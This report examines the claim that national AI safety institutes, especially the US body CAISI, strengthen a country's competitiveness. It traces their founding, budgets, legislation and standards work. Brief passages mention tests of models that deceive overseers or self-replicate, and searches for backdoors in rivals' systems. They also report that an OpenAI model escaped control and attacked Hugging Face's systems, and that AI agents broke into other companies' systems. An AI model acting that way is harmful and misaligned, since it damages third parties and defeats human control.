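# The argument that national AI safety institutes protect a country's competitiveness in AI

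## The argument and the institutions it concerns

A national AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods, guidance and standards for testing them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in the autumn of 2023, and Singapore set up a similar body at about the same time. Such institutes usually have no power to regulate. Governments at first justified them mainly by the dangers of AI. The competitiveness argument is that an institute strengthens its country's economic and security position against other countries. This argument was also present from the beginning, and it has since become the leading justification in Washington. Officials and companies have made versions of it under both President Biden and President Trump, whose administrations otherwise differed sharply on AI policy.

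### What an institute does

Most of the work is evaluation, meaning structured tests of what a model can do, how easily people can misuse it, or how well its safeguards hold. Four areas for early tests appear in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the British body:

- abilities that help someone do deliberate harm, such as mounting cyberattacks or working with dangerous biology and chemistry;
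- effects on society, including manipulation, biased outputs and loss of trust in institutions;
- the strength of the safeguards that developers build around a model;
- loss of control, which covers abilities such as deceiving human overseers or self-replication.

The British government gave two reasons for doing this work itself. First, developers ran most tests of the strongest models themselves, and no outsider could verify the results. Second, tests that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments have. For example, an evaluator can hardly judge whether a model's advice on a chemical weapon is dangerous without knowing what it takes to build one.

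An institute needs a developer's cooperation to see a model before its release. The US institute, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, it would receive major new models before and after their public release and planned to suggest ways to make them safer. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Developers frequently supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so testers can measure capabilities that the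 safeguards would otherwise hide. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

Institutes also write guidance and advise the rest of government. In March 2026 NIST (2026) published the US institute's survey of how organisations monitor AI systems after deployment, based on three workshops and a literature review. NIST's list of the institute's output also includes a paper on the statistics of model evaluations, joint tests with the British institute, and an agreement to support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI. The list contains several assessments of models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

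An institute's evaluation is not a licence to release a model. The UK government wrote that its institute is not a regulator, takes no responsibility for release decisions and does not aim to designate any system as "safe". Its evaluations are not pass/fail tests. The US agreements are also meant to produce voluntary product improvements. A developer that dislikes a finding can release the model anyway, so an institute's effect depends on what developers and officials do with its results.

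### The founding of the two institutes

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million in funding. The taskforce was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce and then, within a few months, the Frontier AI Taskforce (Center for AI Safety, *National Institutions for AI Safety*). Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced on 26 October 2023 that it would become a permanent AI Safety Institute, according to the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. The founding paper followed on 2 November, at the close of an international AI safety summit hosted by Britain. The taskforce's researchers formed the institute's core. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

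The United States announced its institute at the same summit, on 1 November, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The US Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) lists the institute's tasks as facilitating standards for the safety, security and testing of models, developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing test environments for researchers. The department placed the institute in NIST, which has worked on measurement for more than 120 years.

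The US body has had three names:

- **November 2023:** US AI Safety Institute.
- **June 2025:** Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change together with a new statement of tasks.
- **Autumn 2026:** Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The institute's latest name reflects an executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), in which President Trump directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications. The order defines the new term to cover exactly the technologies that the law already calls artificial intelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* was using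 the institute's new name by 12 October. The institute's formal remit changed little. The six tasks on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

CAISI, as this report calls the body under all its titles, is small, receiving $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In early November 2026 it had no permanent director, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). It had also stopped publishing its research.

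### Four senses of competitiveness

People who say that an institute makes a country more competitive may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the rest.

A country leads in capability when its best models outperform everyone else's. Trump had this kind of lead in mind when he called off the signing of an order on AI on 21 May 2026. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) reports that he did not want to do anything to hinder the American lead.

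The US government has a programme to export the country's full range of AI technology, from chips to models to standards, to allies and partners. The programme is described in the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. A country can gain market share this way without having the strongest model, if its products are cheaper or easier to obtain.

Influence over rules means a say in the technical standards and regulations that other countries adopt. In June 2025 Lutnick gave CAISI the job of ensuring American dominance of international AI standards and guarding against foreign regulation he considered burdensome (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*).

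Security against rivals means protection from harm that could come from other states or from people using their technology. The same statement directs CAISI to look for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, or a hidden behaviour that someone can trigger later.

The White House tends to treat these kinds of advantage as one. On its website, it predicts that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will have the power to set global standards, which will in turn bring economic and security rewards. This may prove right, but gaining one kind of advantage can also weaken another. Selling advanced chips abroad, for example, raises market share but gives the buyers the means to train competing models.

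The order that Trump eventually signed on 2 June 2026 shows the same tension within a single measure. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a voluntary programme of early government access to the most advanced models. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access before release. The final text asks for about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). More time with a model gives the government a better chance to find and close security holes that attackers could use the model to exploit. If the developer holds back the release in the meantime, it loses weeks of sales. The delay harms the lead in capability less directly, because the developer already has the model and can keep working on the next one. Whether 90 days would have made the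 United States more competitive than 30 therefore depends on which sense of competitiveness is meant.

### The argument in five premises

In October 2024, more than sixty companies, trade associations, universities and advocacy groups made a brief version of the argument in a letter asking congressional leaders to give the institute a basis in law. In the letter, published by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), the signatories called the institute's work essential to American innovation, leadership and national security. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, which campaign on AI's risks. With the claims that officials have added, the argument has five premises.

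1. *An institute gives its country influence over international standards.* The signatories of the 2024 letter warned that without one the United States would "risk letting other countries write the rules". The idea is that a country with tested methods of measurement has something to put on the table when others negotiate. For the premise to hold, the institute itself has to add influence beyond what the country's companies and the size of its market already provide.

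2. *An institute raises trust in AI, and trust raises adoption.* Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, presented this as a chain in June 2024, on slides from NIST (2024): "Safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation." The British founding paper contains a similar promise, that safer AI would lead to more use of AI in Britain. The chain has three links, and a break in any of them is enough to stop it. It also matters whose trust is in question, since more adoption at home is not the same as more sales abroad.

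3. *An institute tells the government how strong rivals' models are.* CAISI's assessments of DeepSeek and Z.ai models serve this purpose, and NIST counts a clear view of the international competition among the benefits of its agreements with American developers. The knowledge is worth something only if the measurements are accurate and officials act on them, for instance when they decide what to export or what software to allow on government systems.

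4. *An institute finds security threats early.* The British government hoped that evaluations would act as an early warning system for some of the most serious risks. "Early" has to mean before an attacker makes use of the ability in question, which is why defenders put so much weight on access before release. The finding must also reach somebody who can fix the problem.

5. *An institute does all this without costing the country its lead.* Defenders point to the voluntary agreements and the absence of any power to block a release. Some go further. When the institute signed its first agreements in 2024, Kelly called safety "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation", which would make testing a source of the lead and not merely harmless to it. The argument needs only the weaker claim. It can even survive some delay, provided that the delay is too short to let a rival catch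 up.

The first four premises each describe a separate benefit, so if one is false, the others can still support a narrower conclusion. An institute that did nothing for exports but caught dangerous cyber capabilities in time would still make its country more secure. The fifth premise is different because if it were false, and testing did make a country lose its lead, defenders would have to show that the benefits outweighed the loss. That would mean comparing things as different as months of progress and attacks that never happened.

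### Two objections

One objection is that testing slows a country down relative to its competitors. Competitors who face no such process gain time whenever staff have to prepare a model for government evaluators or a finished model has to wait for their results. Voluntary arrangements may also become mandatory. The objection is to the fifth premise, and evidence about delays, costs and the size of the lead can in principle settle it.

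Other critics object to how the argument affects an institute's work. They say that an institute that must justify itself by national advantage will come to choose its projects on that basis and drop safety aims that bring no advantage. They can point to the consortium of outside organisations that NIST (2023) described as a core element of the new institute. In 2026 the consortium removed "safety" from its name and turned to AI innovation and adoption (The National, 2026). This example is suggestive at most, because the consortium's six task groups still work on measurement and evaluation.

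This objection can hold even if all five premises are true. The premises concern a country's position relative to other countries, and some safety work has little to do with relative position. Psychological harm from chatbots affects people wherever they live, and so would an AI system that escaped human control. Research that reduces such harms everywhere gives no country an advantage over others. An institute could abandon this research and still satisfy every premise by shaping standards, reassuring customers, measuring Chinese models and catching cyber threats, all without delaying a release. The trust premise might preserve some of the research if customers cared enough about a particular harm to choose their supplier accordingly, but they may not care about the harms that matter most. Showing that an institute makes its country more competitive therefore doesn't answer these critics.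 An answer would have to compare what the institute tested and published before the competitive case took over with what it has tested and published since.

Defenders can answer that without a competitive purpose, there might realistically be no institute at all. When Lutnick renamed the US body in 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had signed the 2024 letter, welcomed the news. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie gave the group's view that the core mission had survived the renaming because of bipartisan support for keeping the United States ahead in AI.

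## How the argument has been used in US politics

The coalition behind the competitiveness argument formed in 2024, when companies, universities and advocacy groups wrote to Congress three times in support of NIST and its new institute. They first asked for funding, then for a law making the institute permanent. As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed such a law, and the last full-year budget for the institute, now called CAISI, was $10 million, the same as in 2024.

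### The letters of 2024

The first letter, dated 23 April, went to the leaders of the House and Senate appropriations committees, which decide how much federal agencies may spend. More than 80 organisations signed it, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024), which helped organise it. They asked Congress to give NIST the full $48 million it had requested for AI-related work, including the institute's. Dan Correa, the federation's chief executive, said that "global competitiveness on a key emerging technology" was at stake.

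The signatories had little else in common. They included Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union, the consumer group Public Citizen and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. They could all endorse American leadership in technology as a reason to support the institute, even if they wanted different things from it.

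On 29 July a similar group wrote to the leaders of the Senate Commerce and House Science committees, this time to ask for a statute. The Commerce Department had created the institute on its own authority, so a later administration could abolish it in the same way. Gastfriend (2024), in *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*, reported more than 45 signatories and quoted the organisers' reasons, which match two of the five premises. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the country could "set the tone for the rest of the world", which is the premise about influence. Jason Oxman, the head of a technology trade association, spoke of building trust in AI so that people would adopt it at home and abroad.

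The October letter to the four leaders of the House and Senate, which warned about other countries writing the rules, had the strongest corporate backing. Meta had joined the coalition in July, and now Google, Anthropic, chipmakers such as Intel and Micron, and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin signed too. The American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen signed only the April letter. That letter covered all of NIST's work on AI, so they may not have signed later because the request was narrower, rather than because they were uneasy about the competitive case.

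By October, a committee in each chamber had approved a bill. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, sponsored S. 4178. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, led H.R. 9497. The signatories of the letter published by SIIA asked the chambers to agree on a single text and pass it before the end of the year. Neither bill came to a vote of the full House or Senate, and both lapsed when the two-year Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

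The appeal for more money also failed. The institute received $10 million in fiscal 2024 and in each of the next two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

### The argument under a new administration

On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Because no statute had established the institute, his administration was free to close it or give it a new purpose. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February.

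The new administration's first major statement on AI was unfriendly to the idea that safety work is a national asset. At an international summit in Paris on 11 February, Vice President J.D. Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building, and gave power plants and chip factories as examples. This goes against the fifth premise, that an institute does not set the country back in the race. However, Vance was mainly criticizing regulation, especially European regulation, and he acknowledged that some safety concerns remained. Someone who defended voluntary tests as a service to American industry could still hope that the administration would listen.

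Companies made that case a month later, when the White House asked the public what its planned AI Action Plan should contain. Anthropic recommended keeping the institute and building on its existing testing agreements. It wanted the government to be able to assess powerful models quickly for national security risks, whether the models were American or foreign. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between the government and AI companies that would give participants relief from state AI laws, and suggested that a "reimagined" institute might run it. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to want the institute, apart from the country's competitiveness, because it would rather deal with one federal body than with fifty state legislatures.

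The Action Plan followed in July 2025, a month after the institute's renaming, under the title *Winning the Race*. It gave CAISI a long list of tasks, including these:

- testing frontier models for national security risks together with their developers and with agencies that know about weapons and cyberattacks;
- examining adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and other malicious behaviour, and assessing how far foreign systems have spread and how the international competition stands;
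- studying whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions, and publishing the results where appropriate;
- helping other federal agencies to run their own evaluations.

The third premise, measuring rivals' models, had played no part in the October 2024 letter, but such measurement now made up a good share of the institute's work. The plan also went beyond rivalry, giving CAISI a role in a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on how to interpret and control AI systems.

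### The bills of 2026

Obernolte raised the question of a statute again in January 2026, at a hearing that MeriTalk covered. He said CAISI had kept many of the same functions under both administrations and that it was unhealthy for each new administration to start a brand-new agency. This argument for continuity would apply to any agency doing useful work. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed that putting CAISI into law was an "important part of the larger AI agenda". He wanted it to concentrate on standards because he thought good ones would help AI spread through many industries. His argument is close to the second premise, but it is about standards rather than safety.

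Cantwell and Young introduced a new version of their bill on 26 February with Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrat John Hickenlooper. Cantwell promised that the bill would keep the United States ahead in "AI-driven innovation and competitiveness for decades to come", MeriTalk reported. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would give CAISI the mission of helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI. CAISI could use only public information or what developers chose to share. Its 17 functions would include adversarial testing, safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and a list of priority occupations for job training. The bill would also create a coalition with allies on standards, which would exclude China unless it met certain trade conditions.

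Advocates meanwhile asked for more money again. Twenty-six organisations wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee on 21 April that fully funding NIST's AI work was critical to keeping the country's "edge". The letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), repeats word for word a sentence about maintaining technological leadership from the letter of April 2024. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the 2024 letter, but no developer of frontier models signed this one. This is weak evidence that the companies had lost interest, because SIIA, a trade association, did sign, and three developers made their testing agreements with CAISI within weeks. ABC News reported that by August OpenAI had separately asked policymakers for more money and support for CAISI.

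The House effort began on 4 June with a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, from Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Obernolte presented it as a way to reduce risks while ensuring that the United States "continues to lead the world in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). He and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills so each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. The part on CAISI became H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act.

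On 25 June the House science committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill that would rename the US institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation and forbid it to regulate, make rules or enforce them. The committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* describes the bill's purpose as evaluating risks to national and economic security while supporting American leadership. The vote shows the argument's appeal to both parties, but members also had little reason to oppose a body that could not compel anyone to act.

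The members agreed less readily about funding. H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this "insufficient" for everything the bill would require CAISI to do and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also favoured a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill later.

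Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire. According to the House Science Committee's record of the session, members accepted several additions, which would have CAISI develop standards for AI agents, support research on explaining how models work, and track trends in the use of AI to conduct AI research without human involvement. The sponsor of a Democratic proposal for assessments of AI's safety for children withdrew it.

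In July, Obernolte made a different case for giving CAISI more money, citing an accident that had happened at an American company and had nothing to do with China. OpenAI had just disclosed that it had lost control of one of its models, which had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. At a hearing that week, Obernolte said this showed how urgent CAISI's mission was and that CAISI really needed closer to $100 million a year. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had already said she would have voted for his amendment. Kratsios, who had spoken of standards in January, told Obernolte that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", because people who can test models earn far more in private companies, as FedScoop reported.

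Nevertheless, H.R. 9363 did not reach the House floor. As of mid-September, the full House had not voted on any of the package's bills that had passed the science committee (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped to combine the pieces into one bill for a vote in December. Recombining them carries a risk for CAISI, because the original draft's most disputed provision would have blocked, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. The CAISI measure had no visible opponents as a separate bill, but opposition to other provisions could defeat a combined one.

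The House could move quickly on AI when it wanted to. It passed a bill on the electricity costs of data centres by 417 votes to 3 before its early recess for the elections, according to Financial Express' *Trump’s ‘next oil’ boom targeted in new US bill* (2026). It was the only AI-related bill scheduled that week, and it dealt with a cost that voters could see on their electricity bills.

People who wanted the government to do less also used rivalry with China as an argument. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told an industry conference that competition with China was the argument he heard against safety rules. In July officials were debating whether to restrict Chinese models, which many American companies had adopted because they were cheap. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, objected that such restrictions would mainly benefit OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a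 "duopoly" trying to eliminate open-source competition, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Officials who had earlier stopped similar proposals worried that such measures would stifle innovation. Everyone in this debate accepted that the United States should stay ahead, but they disagreed about whether government intervention would help it do so.

### CAISI's budget

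An authorisation, such as the one in H.R. 9363, sets out what an agency may do and how much Congress intends to let it spend. The money comes from a separate annual appropriation, which can be smaller, so CAISI would not automatically receive the $20 million if H.R. 9363 became law.

For fiscal 2026, congressional appropriators set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research but "up to" $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. NIST's total budget rose from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion that year, but nearly all of the increase went to projects that individual members of Congress had chosen. Funding for NIST's own laboratory programmes fell slightly, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026).

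The Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, gained more from the competition with China. The bureau, which enforces limits on exports such as advanced chips, received a 25 percent budget increase, to $235 million, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. That increase was more than four times CAISI's total budget.

For fiscal 2027, the Trump administration requested about $16 million more for CAISI, for a total of $27 million, citing America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign systems. The other $5 million would go to research and published evaluations to promote AI that protects "free speech and American values".

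The administration made this request while proposing to cut NIST's total budget by more than half. Much of that cut would come from ending one-off projects and a programme that helps small manufacturers, but research would also lose money, including $28 million for quantum science and $19 million for biotechnology. Because of the competitive case, CAISI was among the few parts of NIST that the White House wanted to expand. The House's spending proposal would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration requested, so expanding CAISI would probably take money from other research.

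The table compares the sums under discussion, with the British institute for scale. The British figure follows from the ratio that ABC News reported.

| Budget or proposal | Amount a year | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $10 million | Appropriated |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | Approved in committee only |
| Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | about $27 million | Congress has not decided |
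| Obernolte's preferred level | $100 million | Not enacted |
| UK AISI | about $80 million | Current budget |

At the requested level, CAISI would still have only about a third of the British institute's funding, although most of the leading AI companies are American. Only Obernolte's figure would make CAISI the better funded of the two.

The US government has no full-year budget for fiscal 2027. It is running on a temporary funding measure that expires on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Such measures usually hold agencies near the previous year's level, which would give CAISI about $10 million.

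### Directors, the company accord and the Super Intelligence Force

CAISI also had trouble keeping a director. The administration appointed Collin Burns in April 2026 and removed him after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. The Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Chris Fall replaced him but resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department then said it might name a permanent successor within weeks, according to Straight Arrow News, but in early November the director of NIST was still filling in.

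Burns's removal is awkward for the competitiveness argument. A testing institute needs people who understand the strongest models, and most such people have worked for the few companies that build them. If a dispute with one company can disqualify its former staff, the institute loses some of the best candidates when its supporters say the country most needs its work.

The White House also began to pursue the aims behind the argument by other means. At the end of September, after OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, the administration followed Executive Order 14409 by reaching a voluntary accord with six developers. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would check whether AI systems behave as their designers intend. They also agreed to prevent their tools from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways,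 according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", but by early November his administration had not explained how it would check that the companies were complying.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI and ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force, which answers to the president and his chief of staff. The other leaders Trump named come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of War and the government's personnel office, and none come from the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI.

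Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the task force is responsible for putting the accord into practice, and that Clayton may allow the industry to set up its own organisation for safety and security standards. Private auditors and an industry standards body would do some of the work that the 2024 letters cited as a reason to have a government institute. They could also make CAISI more useful if the task force asked CAISI to set the auditors' methods or check their results.

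In November the White House said Trump had formally established the force and commissioned a report on AI's risks from his council of science advisers. It did not answer specific questions about CAISI. Critics feared the staff's informal reporting to the White House would politicise the institute's findings or soften them to suit the industry. Others thought closeness to the president might bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, according to ABC News.

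### After the November elections

The elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice.

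Republicans hope to pass the House package before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The text that the newspaper described in late November would establish CAISI in law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, five times the annual amount in the bill the science committee approved. If the package fails, H.R. 9363 and the Senate bill will lapse, as their predecessors did two years ago.

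Trahan and Obernolte's partnership on the package is under strain. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the part that sets safety rules for developers of the most powerful models, and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules, and would require developers to report more incidents and accept audits when they use AI to build better AI. Democrats can get more of these changes in January than in December, so they have less reason to settle now. This doesn't apply to the stand-alone CAISI bill, because they have already voted for it.

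The competitive case is likely to survive the change of majority. Lau and colleagues reported that a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, chaired by two Democrats and a Republican, wants to curb the technology's dangers without giving up American leadership. Industry groups are also adjusting. Two days after the elections, Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, called on the next Congress to set AI safety standards. It also hoped for more attention to consumer protection and access to the technology's benefits (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

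### Why broad support brought so little

CAISI has had more varied supporters than most causes in American technology policy, and few of them had to give anything up to support it. A company could sign a letter without losing anything, and a member of Congress could vote for a body with no power over anyone. It was harder to decide which programme should lose money to pay for CAISI and which bill should get time on the House floor. The argument offers little guidance on those decisions, because it gives a reason to have an institute but no way to tell whether $10 million is enough to keep the country ahead or $100 million is too little. Even Obernolte, the argument's most persistent champion in the House, could not defend a particular figure.

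Export controls were easier to argue for than CAISI. Their supporters could point to chips that reach China despite the rules, while CAISI's supporters had to describe a less visible benefit, such as a standard that another country might otherwise have written. In November the leaders of both parties in the House backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

The executive branch had little need for a statute. Without one, it had already renamed CAISI, given it new tasks, changed its director and signed agreements with developers. A law would have fixed the institute's purpose and made such actions harder for a president. Kratsios still supported a law, but in the autumn the White House focused on an accord and a task force that did not need a vote in Congress.

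The argument's clearest success may be that CAISI remained open after the administration that created it left office, though it is hard to say how much the argument contributed. The institute cost little, had no power to obstruct anyone, and gave companies a single federal office to deal with, so a government indifferent to the competitiveness argument might also have kept it. The next administration can close it without anyone's approval unless Congress acts.

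## Whether an institute gives a country more influence over international AI standards

An institute can give its country some influence over how other governments test AI, but there is little evidence so far that this extends to formal international standards. CAISI's clearest success is a draft guide to testing language models, which an international network of institutes used as the main basis for its own guidance in July 2026. No published international standard has yet come out of CAISI's work. The first premise holds only if CAISI adds to the influence the United States already had through older parts of NIST and through American companies.

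### From a test method to an international standard

Standards organisations define a standard as a document that the interested parties have agreed by consensus and a recognised body has approved, according to NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026). CAISI's guides do not qualify, because NIST publishes them on its own authority. An international standard needs the agreement of other countries. Countries usually negotiate AI standards in SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

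In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project to bring better-prepared proposals into this system and get them through it faster. It calls the proposals "zero drafts", and NIST describes four steps:

1. NIST suggests topics and asks companies, researchers and others which ones matter most.
2. It publishes an outline for each chosen topic and collects comments.
3. It writes a full draft and revises it after more comments.
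4. It submits the text to a standards organisation as a proposal for a new project.

The draft furthest along is a set of templates developers can use to describe their models and datasets to the public. It began with NIST's outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025), which was open for comment until 17 October 2025. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) replied that NIST's work with industry on such "pre-standards" was essential to American leadership in AI.

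The full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), came out in July 2026 and lists the information that developers should or could provide. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected that the draft covers models and datasets but not whole AI systems. The group argued that many of the most serious risks come from the way a model interacts with user interfaces and other companies' components (CADE, *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*).

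Comments closed on 16 September, and NIST said that the next revision might be the final one. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) confirms that NIST would submit the text to a standards organisation only after the final revision. NIST took 16 months to reach a first full draft, and the formal standards process had not yet begun.

A second zero draft, on how to test and evaluate AI, is closer to CAISI's own work. By the end of July NIST had published only an outline of it. The draft will offer a general framework without specific test methods, so any country that adopts it will not be adopting CAISI's tests. There is a good case for leaving out specific methods, because models improve so quickly that a test may become too easy before a committee has voted on it.

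The NIST AI Consortium, the renamed group of outside organisations that works with NIST, contributes to both drafts. One of its task groups is preparing the draft on testing, and another is writing standard templates for documentation, according to ExecutiveGov. More than 280 organisations belonged to the original consortium. Through the consortium, NIST can find out what industry will accept before the international negotiations start.

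The next steps are the same for every country. In the United States, experts, most of them from companies, agree on a position in a national committee that mirrors SC 42. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation, then casts the country's single vote. NIST takes part, but describes government agencies as one set of stakeholders among many.

Under ISO and IEC rules, a new project in a committee as large as SC 42 needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and at least five participating members must offer experts to work on it. Those experts write and revise the text. The text becomes a full international standard if two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. Abstentions do not count. The process can easily take three years.

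A published standard is not binding by itself, but customers and governments can give companies reasons to follow it. A hospital may buy only from suppliers certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how organisations manage AI. Legislators may reward companies that follow an international standard, or they may use national guidance instead, as Texas did in a law that took effect in January 2026. The law gives companies a legal defence if they follow NIST's guidance on the risks of generative AI or another recognised framework.

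Trade rules can give international standards more force. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Peru used this rule in 2002 to win a case against the European Union, whose regulation on the sale of sardines departed from an international food standard. A country that shapes a standard can therefore affect other countries' regulations. However, the agreement covers goods and not services, so it would apply to a medical device that contains AI, but perhaps not to a chatbot sold online.

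### Whether writing the first draft helps a country's companies

If SC 42 adopted NIST's documentation templates, American developers that already used them would have little to change, while a French or Korean developer that used another format would have to rewrite its documents and retrain its staff. The American companies would also have known earlier what the standard would require.

The strongest evidence for such an advantage comes from mobile phones. *An Empirical Study on the Determinants of Essential Patent Claims in Compatibility Standards* (Bekkers, Bongard and Nuvolari, 2011) examined patents connected with a third-generation mobile standard. A patent is "essential" if nobody can build a compliant product without using it, so its owner can collect royalties from competitors. The study found that a company's involvement in writing the standard was a better predictor of whether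 its patents became essential than their technical value was.

Marc Rysman and Timothy Simcoe (2008), in *Patents and the Performance of Voluntary Standard-Setting Organizations*, studied patents that companies had disclosed to four standards organisations while standards were being written. Other inventors cited these patents unusually often even before the disclosure, and much more often after it. Standards organisations thus seem to choose technology that is already good, but their choice also makes that technology more important.

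National institutions also affect a country's influence over standards. In *The New Global Rulers*, Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli (2011) surveyed companies in the United States and Europe about their part in ISO and IEC standards. European companies tended to get involved earlier and to have more influence, which Büthe and Mattli attributed to how countries organise standards work at home. European countries usually have one national standards body that can collect views and speak for everyone, while the United States has many competing organisations. This gives the first premise some support, since a government body that coordinates American positions could reduce the disadvantage. NIST already coordinates positions for federal agencies, but through its Information Technology Laboratory rather than CAISI.

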